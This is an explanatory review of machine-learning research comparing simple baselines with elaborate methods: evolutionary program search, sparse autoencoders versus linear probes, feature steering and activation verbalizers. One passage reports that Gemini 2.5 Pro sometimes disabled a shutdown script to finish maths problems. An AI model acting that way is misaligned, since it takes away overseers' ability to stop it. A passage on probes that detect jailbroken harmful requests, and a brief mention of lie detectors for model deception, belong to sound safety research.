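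*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same method for its baseline and added the parts of larger systems one at a time. It compared 30 search designs on 12 combinations of model and problem, using 3.1 million generated programs. The top-ranked design rewrote the best earlier program 80% of the time and a random earlier one the rest of the time, but its lead wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of designs tested. Designs with the full set of parts from OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, ranked last. Islands and archives therefore can't explain most of the evolutionary systems' success on these problems, though some parts helped on particular problems.

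Several studies favour evolution over plain sampling. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), both methods used the same number of samples to improve the training of a small language model, and evolutionary search overtook independent sampling after the first round. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports ten runs per method on a network-control task, each with 64 proposals. Evolution kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also includes a version without evolution, and only the full system beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles.

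The most expensive test comes from Google DeepMind itself. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes proofs for a computer to check. The full version used evolutionary search and could call AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover. It solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent that had neither component and made each attempt independently then solved the same nine.

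On two of the harder problems, however, the full agent was two to five times cheaper. It also beat a version that had AlphaProof but no evolution, so the evolutionary search probably saved money there. On most of the others, the full agent cost about twice as much as the simpler agents. The comparison favours the full agent because it had already solved all nine problems, and any problem that only the basic agent could solve would be missing. Tsoukalas and colleagues had chosen the full agent because simpler ones did poorly on competition problems at the time. They attribute the basic agent's success partly to better language models, and expect that the full agent's remaining advantage may shrink as models improve further.

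## Sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes and random features

Simple baselines have also done well against elaborate tools for studying what happens inside a trained network. One of the most popular is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, each meant to stand for one concept that a person can understand. Researchers have tested the component in question, the learned set of features, by training an ordinary classifier on the raw activations instead, and by replacing part of the set with random numbers.

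### Two ways to read activations

A linear probe looks for one chosen property, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, the probe computes

score = w · x + b,

which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A high score means "harmful". Someone has to supply labelled examples of both kinds, and training finds the weights that separate them best.

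An SAE needs no labels. It is a small network with two halves, an encoder that turns the activations into feature values z, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the activations from them:

- z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))
- x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are tables of learned weights and the b's are learned constants. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training makes the rebuilt activations x̂ as close as possible to x. Some SAEs use a penalty on the total size of z instead of TopK, which also pushes most features to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, the pattern the feature adds to the activations when active.

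Suppose the activations are just two numbers, and an SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0.8) for cooking. The encoder uses the same directions, the constants are zero, and K is 1, so the SAE keeps only the highest-scoring feature. For the activations (1.2, 1.6), French scores 1.2, questions scores 1.6 and cooking scores 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. The SAE keeps cooking, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), a perfect reconstruction. French and questions together would also reconstruct the activations perfectly, but K = 1 rules out using both. Cooking is the correct feature only if the model itself has a concept of cooking, and the perfect reconstruction is no evidence that it does.

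For the activations (2.0, 0.5), the scores are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.6. The SAE keeps only the French score and returns (2.0, 0), which discards the 0.5. A probe for questions applied to the raw activations could have used that value.

To turn an SAE into a classifier, researchers usually pick the k features whose average values differ most between the positive and negative examples, and train a linear probe on those alone. The SAE probe therefore uses only a few features, while an ordinary probe can use every activation.

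### Why a few features might generalise better

A classifier can pick up patterns that hold in its training data but not elsewhere. If every harmful prompt in the data happens to be an instruction and many harmless ones are questions, a probe may learn to rely on question marks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expected SAE probes to resist this. They assumed that "harmful intent" is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would have a feature for each. A probe limited to those features could pick up little else, whereas an ordinary probe could combine many weak, misleading cues.

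The prediction is about new kinds of data. On data like the training set, Smith and colleagues expected ordinary probes to do at least as well, because these probes, unlike the SAE's features, are trained on labels.

### Harmful requests under unfamiliar jailbreaks

They published their test in March 2025. It used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open language models. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply. Some harmful-looking prompts had an instruction that made them innocuous, such as asking how many words the text contained.

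Smith and colleagues tested generalisation on 3,850 examples from other collections, with two jailbreaks and two innocuous instructions that were not in the probes' training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did almost perfectly on familiar data but, contrary to the prediction, were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

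Some of the loss comes from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original x, its AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. That probe could use everything in x̂, so the restriction to a few features can't explain its lower score. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

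The test has two weaknesses as a comparison. The ordinary probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for the SAE probe to do better. More seriously, the team had used SAE features to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed several differences of this kind before training the probes. This helped the ordinary probe by removing some of the misleading correlations that SAE probes were supposed to be better at resisting. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they could plausibly have found the problems without an SAE, given more time. A run on the uncleaned data would have shown how much the cleaning mattered.

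The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and other groups' failures on related tasks. They found it hard to say why the SAE probes did worse. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts. Or the SAE may represent the misleading patterns as neatly as the real ones, so that a probe is no more likely to rely on the real ones.

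### Adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods

A single task might happen to be a bad one for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They again used Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main results on a Llama model. Two of the researchers also worked on the DeepMind test, so the two results aren't fully independent.

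They asked whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods, ranging from logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe) to small neural networks, would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes among the choices. This "quiver of arrows" test, as they call it, is fairer to SAEs than comparing averages, because a method that usually loses can still be useful if one can tell in advance when it will win.

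With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. This can happen when the best validation score is due to luck, as with the agent scaffolds in code evolution.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when conditions were difficult, and tried four kinds of difficulty:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
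- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Shifted data:** eight datasets with changed test examples, for instance translated into another language, or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results when data was scarce or imbalanced. With noisy labels or shifted data, the validation examples would have been misleading, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with noisy labels and often worse on shifted data.

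One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after translation into French. It responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Someone reading its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no reason to suspect this. So a feature can be easy to understand and still be narrower than the concept it seems to represent, and restricting a probe to a few such features doesn't protect it from distribution shift.

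The team also asked a language model to rank features by relevance, and removed those that looked spuriously correlated with the label in the training data. On two tasks this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. Spurious features therefore explained only a small part of the decline.

### Successes that simpler methods reproduced

Kantamneni and colleagues did find several things that SAEs seemed good at, and then looked for simpler methods that could do the same.

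An Anthropic team reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. The team used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. With the Anthropic approach, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the Anthropic baseline also used the highest value of each raw activation, which works poorly because a single activation has no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent improvement had come from comparing SAE probes that used the whole prompt with baselines that used only the last token.

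SAE features also exposed faults in datasets. In a set of human-written and AI-written texts, one feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it mostly responded to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation.

In CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, an SAE feature flagged sentences that were plainly ungrammatical but labelled as correct. Logistic regression flagged similar ones. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time.

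These reproductions are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. In both cases, the researchers first used an SAE to find the fault, then checked whether a probe could find it too, which is much easier when you know what to look for. A fair comparison would give the same dataset to two groups, one with only SAEs and the other with only probes, and record who noticed the problem and how quickly.

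The SAE feature also beat logistic regression by a considerable margin on the mislabelled CoLA sentences. That makes sense, since logistic regression was trained on the wrong labels and the feature wasn't. But the two were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences that were labelled correctly from the start.

### Whether SAEs find the right features

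These results leave open whether the idea of sparse features is wrong or current SAEs just learn bad ones. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each example by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of features and sparsity.

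When every feature was equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder recovered almost none of them. One kind got only 3 of the 3,200 features approximately right, yet it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, where 100% would be a perfect reconstruction. The fourth kind, which applies TopK to each example separately, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the problem was solvable.

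In real models, some features are much more common than others. When the test's features varied in frequency in a similar way, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, nearly all of them the most common ones. The rarest features appeared about once in 300,000 examples, so missing them barely affects the reconstruction. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Unlike real models, this test had no correlations between features.

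In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested the two halves of an SAE separately, also on artificial data, and traced the fault mainly to its learned directions rather than its encoder. They first kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that finds the best sparse combination for each input from scratch. This did not close the gap. When they gave the same procedure the true directions, it recovered the features almost perfectly, even for combinations that never occurred in training.

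They take this as a defence of sparse features and an argument against linear probes. A model may pack many more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions, in which case a weighted sum can't recover some of them. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, their formulas give about 920 dimensions for a good non-linear method and about 20,000 for a linear one. Many models have around 4,000. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors. They also apply to recovering *every* concept, whereas a linear probe needs to recover only one, and harmful intent was evidently easy to read in Gemma.

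On real activations, their slower procedure with better directions beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets tested with Gemma 2 2B. On a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, it also beat probes on the raw activations, which no other unsupervised method did. These results are some evidence that better sparse features could help, but Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, and beating an SAE on Gemma is easier than beating an ordinary probe.

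### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a substitution test on real activations. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 features for 2,304 activations, and built three versions in which part of the SAE stayed random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature are random. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
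- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and may move, but only within about 37 degrees of where they began (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

If the usual measures of SAE quality detect meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should be far ahead of all three. These are the averages over three runs for one kind of SAE, with about 160 features active at a time:

| Version | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Editing score |
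|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probe columns show accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

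Their conclusion that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The headline figures take the best random version for each measure, so the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single random version did about as well as the trained SAE on every measure. In their own tests across two models and several settings, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the random and trained versions are equal, because each version had only three runs.

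Probing and the feature descriptions both depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Two of the three partly random versions have a fully trained encoder, so the version with a frozen encoder is the right control for these measures. It did worse, and only about 30% of its features had descriptions that predicted their activity more than 70% of the time. Even so, picking the best of its 73,728 mostly random features gave accuracy 0.138 above chance, more than half of the trained SAE's 0.221.

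The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, so a mix of 0.8 of the random direction and 0.6 of the concept's direction stays within the limit (0.8² + 0.6² = 1) and has a similarity of 0.6 to the concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a true feature lying within reach of any of these directions is practically zero, but they count only exact matches. Their result under a tighter limit is more convincing. At a similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to the concept, the editing score was still 0.681.

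The editing score is also weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. On Llama 3 8B, one random version of the SAE explained none of the variance and had probing accuracy exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The score averages the rate of successful changes with the rate at which other facts are left unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5.

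This supports Korznikov and colleagues' most careful conclusion, that passing the standard tests is not enough to show that an SAE's features are meaningful. They describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### The defence that SAEs are for discovery

In all the probing tests, the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is the wrong job for an SAE. The reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe with good labels should be expected to win. SAEs are useful when the question is *which* concept matters, because they supply a long list of candidates that nobody had to think of first. (Peng and colleagues also put steering, the subject of a separate dispute, among the tasks where the concept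 is known.)

Their best example comes from earlier work by Movva and others on why some news headlines get more clicks. An SAE trained on numerical representations of the headlines proposed concepts, and the researchers kept those that predicted clicks. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant and got higher helpfulness ratings from people than hypotheses produced by prompting a language model, by older text-analysis methods, or by the same pipeline without the SAE. The last comparison is a component ablation, so this is much better evidence for SAEs than a list of interesting features.

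An unreliable SAE feature also does less damage when it is used to suggest a hypothesis than when it is built into a classifier, which would repeat the feature's mistakes every time. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can check by labeling the headlines directly, without using the SAE again.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the comments on the DeepMind post that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise much better. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about interpretability in general rather than about SAEs. Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that they were now much less sure that an ideal SAE should perform better.

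A DeepMind researcher replied, in an exchange that Marks copied into the comments, that people had originally hoped SAEs would go well beyond discovery and completely break down a model's activations into clear concepts. He said such a breakdown should have done better on this task. Doing slightly worse than a probe would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He also said that the decision to work less on SAEs rested on many results, including how hard it had been to find uses where they beat simple methods.

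I think the defence answers the claim that SAEs are useless, but not this reply. A tool that suggests good hypotheses can be useful even if most of its features are wrong, and the probing tests give no evidence against that use. But saying that SAEs are useful in this way is a weaker claim than the one that attracted so much work to them.

Marks suggested a use for sparse autoencoders between detection and discovery, in which a person knows what is wrong but has no labels to fix it with. In one experiment, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies relied partly on gender. Marks and his colleagues removed the features that looked related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive than it had seemed, but he still thought the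 approach had promise for problems without such a shortcut.

### Trying the simplest method first

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) draws on the team's experience to recommend "method minimalism". This means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, linear probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only when those have failed.

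In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, and they didn't need to look at its activations.

The team also thinks it misjudged its own SAE work in 2024. It had measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of features, without knowing how much an improvement on that measure mattered. It now recommends proxy tasks, concrete problems that stand in for the real goal, and says it learned far more from those. It accepts that SAEs are powerful for discovery, so its remaining disagreement with their defenders is mostly about how much effort to spend on them. It also mentions a counterexample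 to its probing results, in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information in text, although they did worse on English-only data.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made up of such cases but miss real deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal, but doesn't say how they would know that this had happened.

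*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and a measurable result will end up pursuing only the result, because "the metric one eats the other". This could look like the harmful-intent test, which the ordinary probe solved almost perfectly without anyone learning how Gemma represents harm. That is enough for someone who wants to block harmful requests, but a probe can't be trained to find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet thought to label, so the score of 0.999 has little bearing on which tool to use for that purpose.

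## Steering a model with sparse autoencoder features: a result and its rebuttal

Researchers also use SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude Sonnet. For 24 hours people could talk to the resulting chatbot, which kept mentioning the bridge or answered as if it were the bridge. This made SAEs look like a set of labelled controls for a language model. In January 2025 *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) systematically compared SAEs with simpler methods, and SAEs did badly. In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal. They used the same kind of SAE but changed how its features are chosen and labelled, and got much better results.

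### Two sources for a direction

Let h be the activations at one layer, z the current value of an SAE feature, and d that feature's direction. To fix the feature at a chosen value c, a program adds whatever is missing:

h′ = h + (c − z) d

The model then continues its computation from h′. In the earlier example with two activations, the cooking feature had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 2 when the activations were (1.2, 1.6). Fixing the value at 5 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activations, giving (3.0, 4.0). A variant adds a fixed multiple of the direction regardless of the feature's current value: h′ = h + αd, where α is the steering strength.

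The simpler alternative, difference-in-means, needs no SAE. It takes some texts that contain the concept and some that don't, and subtracts one group's average activations from the other's:

- v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)
- h′ = h + αv

Adding αd and adding αv are the same operation, so we can test the SAE's direction by substituting the difference-in-means direction for it. Difference-in-means starts from a concept and needs labelled texts, whereas with an SAE someone has to work out afterwards what each direction represents.

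In AxBench's main runs, the SAE method added the feature's direction because fixing the feature's value scored lower. The blogger dlouapre found that fixing the value worked better when steering Llama 3.1 8B toward the Eiffel Tower, but tested only that concept.

### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench steers two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. Each of these four tasks has 500 concepts. For every concept, the steered model answers ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with it. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), whether it follows the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

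score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring, and two of the model's answers show how it works. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so its score was 0, whereas an ordinary average would have been 1.

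Steering that is too weak also scores 0, because the concept never appears. The right strength differs from feature to feature. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, could partly predict it from how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, with rank correlations of up to about 0.55 in absolute value. AxBench chose the strength separately for each method and concept, using different answers from the ones it scored.

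These are the results for the larger model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added parameters) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction per concept) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |

An average of 0.19 is what a method would get if one answer in eight scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

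Difference-in-means beat the SAE on all four tasks, by 0.12 to 0.13 at the earlier layer of each model but only 0.02 to 0.03 at the later one. Another simple method, steering with a linear probe's direction, did worse than the SAE, averaging 0.098 over the four tasks on Stanford NLP's *AxBench* leaderboard compared with the SAE's 0.165. Probes had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful requests, so a direction that is good for recognising a concept may be poor for making a model write about it.

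### An SAE together with its labels

The 500 concepts were labels of SAE features, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. A language model typically writes each label after looking at texts that activate the feature. AxBench amplified the feature and checked whether the label's concept appeared in the steered model's answer.

If the label is wrong, the SAE method fails even when the feature has a clear and specific effect. Difference-in-means doesn't have this problem, because its training texts were written to fit the label. AxBench therefore tested an SAE together with its labels, and a low score can't show whether the SAE or the labels were at fault. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were a weak point.

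Under this scoring, a small labelling error can lower the score a lot. Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a feature labelled "training" and asked the model for a text drawing of a house. The model built the house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave it 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen count this as the judge's mistake, but the label "muscle training" would probably have prevented it.

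Wu, Arora and colleagues also tried choosing features without the Neuronpedia labels. For each concept, they used labelled texts to find the feature that best detected it. The average score was 0.157, slightly lower than before, so choosing better detectors did not improve steering.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a reason why it wasn't. Some features respond to a concept in the text the model reads, while others make the model write about it, and few do both. One feature was active on the word "primary". Turning it up did nothing until the strength was very high, and then the model kept repeating "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A hair feature from a later layer produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

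Their test for the second kind takes a single run of the model. They turn the feature far up while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and look at the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most directly favours. If r is the rank of the best-placed of these tokens, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

output score = (1 − r/V) p with steering − (1 − r/V) p without it.

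The score is close to 1 if steering makes one of those tokens almost certain. The hair feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005.

When Arad and colleagues dropped features with low output scores from AxBench's tasks for the larger model, the SAE's average rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but not all of it came from the filter. Their rerun without filtering scored 0.293 and 0.387, compared with AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140, which accounts for three quarters of the improvement at layer 31. They suggest that their different sample of instructions or an inconsistent judge might explain the rerun's higher scores. They didn't rerun the baselines, so it's unclear whether those scores would have risen too.

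Dropping a feature also drops its concept from the average. The filtered SAE scores therefore cover only concepts for which the SAE had an effective feature, while the baselines' scores cover all 500. A fairer comparison would have scored the baselines on only the remaining concepts. The filter is still useful because researchers can use it to identify in advance, without labelled data, which features are likely to work.

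### Choosing features with human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were active on posts with the tag and inactive on the others. They measured the fit with a version of F1 that treats every tag as rare:

fit = 2T / (2T + M + 999A)

T is the share of tagged posts that the feature detects, M is the share it misses, and A is the share of untagged posts it falsely flags. The 999 comes from assuming that one post in 1,000 has the tag. A feature that detects 80% of tagged posts has a fit of 0.57 if it falsely flags 0.1% of untagged posts, but only 0.14 if it falsely flags 1%.

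They also required at least 50 posts for each tag and used the output score to remove features with little effect. Each remaining feature took its tag as its label. They tested each feature-label pair on 20 instructions, using some to choose the steering strength and the rest to score the result. They had tuned the thresholds by trial and error on one layer and seven forums, and held out a second layer and the other four forums.

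On several forums, SAE steering did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (about 0.6). That is at least three times the SAE's AxBench score on this model. Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well using the same method with a public set of SAEs.

### What changed

| | AxBench, larger model | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Gemma Scope, layers 20 and 31 | Gemma Scope, layers 17 and 32 |
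| Concepts | Neuronpedia labels | Tags from human users |
| Feature for each concept | The one with that label | One whose activity fits the tag |
| Strength | Tuned for each concept | Tuned for each feature |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |

Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Nobody trained a better SAE for the rebuttal, though the two studies used different layers and Jørgensen and Hansen chose the sparsest versions. Sparsity made little difference in their ablation.

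Steering strength is unlikely to explain the improvement, because AxBench tuned it too. The judge and the instructions are also unlikely explanations. In a control, Jørgensen and Hansen picked 100 features at random, kept the Neuronpedia labels, and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's. The improvement could still come from the features, the labels or the concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a comparison that better isolates the choice of features. They restored the Neuronpedia labels of the features their procedure had selected, then compared those features with the random ones. The selected features steered better, even without the output-score filter, which added only a modest improvement. Choosing features well therefore helps even with Neuronpedia's labels. Part of that gain may come from easier concepts, since a feature that matches a popular tag probably represents a common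 topic, and Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that SAEs learn common topics better.

This makes it puzzling that choosing features with labelled texts didn't help in AxBench. One possible reason is that Wu, Arora and colleagues had to find a feature for each of 500 fixed concepts, whether or not the SAE had a good one, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the pairs that fitted well, using a measure of fit that was very strict about false alarms. Choosing features is also still an unsolved problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores gives worse steering than is possible, across several methods and tasks.

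With HRM and Coconut, other parts of the pipeline produced much of the success credited to the featured component, whereas in AxBench they held the featured component back. An SAE may contain a direction that steers well, but a bad label or a badly chosen feature can make the SAE look useless in the scores. AxBench's result still fairly described what people could get in early 2025 by downloading an SAE with its ready-made labels, as the results for the 100 random features confirm. It was weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's subtitle that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

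### Whether the rivals got the same help

When Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting with the new labels, it also clearly improved, possibly because the model understands a plain tag more easily than a typical Neuronpedia label.

LoRA's score of about 0.6 comes from AxBench's original concepts, which are harder than the ones used to test the SAEs, so the claim that SAEs match LoRA isn't based on a like-for-like comparison. If simpler labels helped prompting, they would probably have helped LoRA too.

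The most important missing comparison is with difference-in-means. Posts tagged "baseball" and posts without that tag are the data it needs, and calculating two averages takes almost no compute. Running it on the same tags would have directly retested AxBench's central claim. Without that run, the rebuttal shows that SAE features can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that they steer better than a direction calculated directly from the tagged posts. Using human tags also removes one of the SAE's main advantages, that it needs no labelled data.

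Jørgensen and Hansen consider whether simpler labels could explain the whole improvement. They point out that the gap between SAE steering and prompting on the concept rating mostly closed, even though both used the same new labels. This is a good argument, because simpler labels should help both methods. The narrower gap also implies that most of prompting's remaining lead comes from fluency and following instructions. This fits their description of feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, since steering gets the concept into the answer but makes the answer worse.

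### Prompting as a rival

The steered models were trained to follow instructions, and a prompt that asks for baseball in every answer relies on that training, so Jørgensen and Hansen expect prompting to be hard to match. The comparison is still fair for someone who just wants answers about baseball, because the instruction is available and takes almost no effort to use. A plain instruction also did better than the SAE in dlouapre's Eiffel Tower experiment.

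A test of whether a feature has the effect its label describes should compare it with other directions added to the same activations, such as a difference-in-means direction or a random one. Prompting is a poor baseline for this test, because a prompt's success gives no evidence about the feature's effect.

Some steering methods can beat prompting even on a model trained on instructions, though. As of November 2025, the leaderboard included HyperSteer, which trains a network to turn a written description into a steering vector. It scored 0.742 and 1.091 on the two tasks with reported scores, where prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. RePS, another trained method, beat prompting on one of the four tasks, by 0.756 to 0.698. Both methods are trained specifically to steer, unlike an SAE. Their results show that editing activations can compete with prompting, so the SAE's low scores aren't due to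 a general limit of that approach.

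## Describing activations in words: baselines that never see the activations

An SAE finds directions but doesn't describe them in words, so bad labels could have made good features look useless in AxBench. In newer tools, a language model writes the descriptions itself. Their developers claim that these descriptions reveal what is happening inside the network, but a language model could also write a plausible description by inferring the network's input. The natural adversarial baseline is therefore a model that is given the input text but not the activations.

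### Three ways to turn activations into text

The model under study is called the target. A second model, the verbalizer, describes the target's activations in words. The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target. A researcher runs the target on some text, copies activations from one of its layers, and inserts them at a placeholder in the verbalizer's prompt.

The simplest method, Patchscopes, uses a copy of the model with no further training. It inserts the activations from one token into the copy, which then completes a sentence such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations from a whole text and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

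An activation oracle is a verbalizer of the second kind with more varied training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's standing instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. If h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the target's, the oracle continues with

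h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖,

which adds the direction of v, rescaled to the length of h. This is the same operation as steering, but the purpose is to let the oracle answer questions about v.

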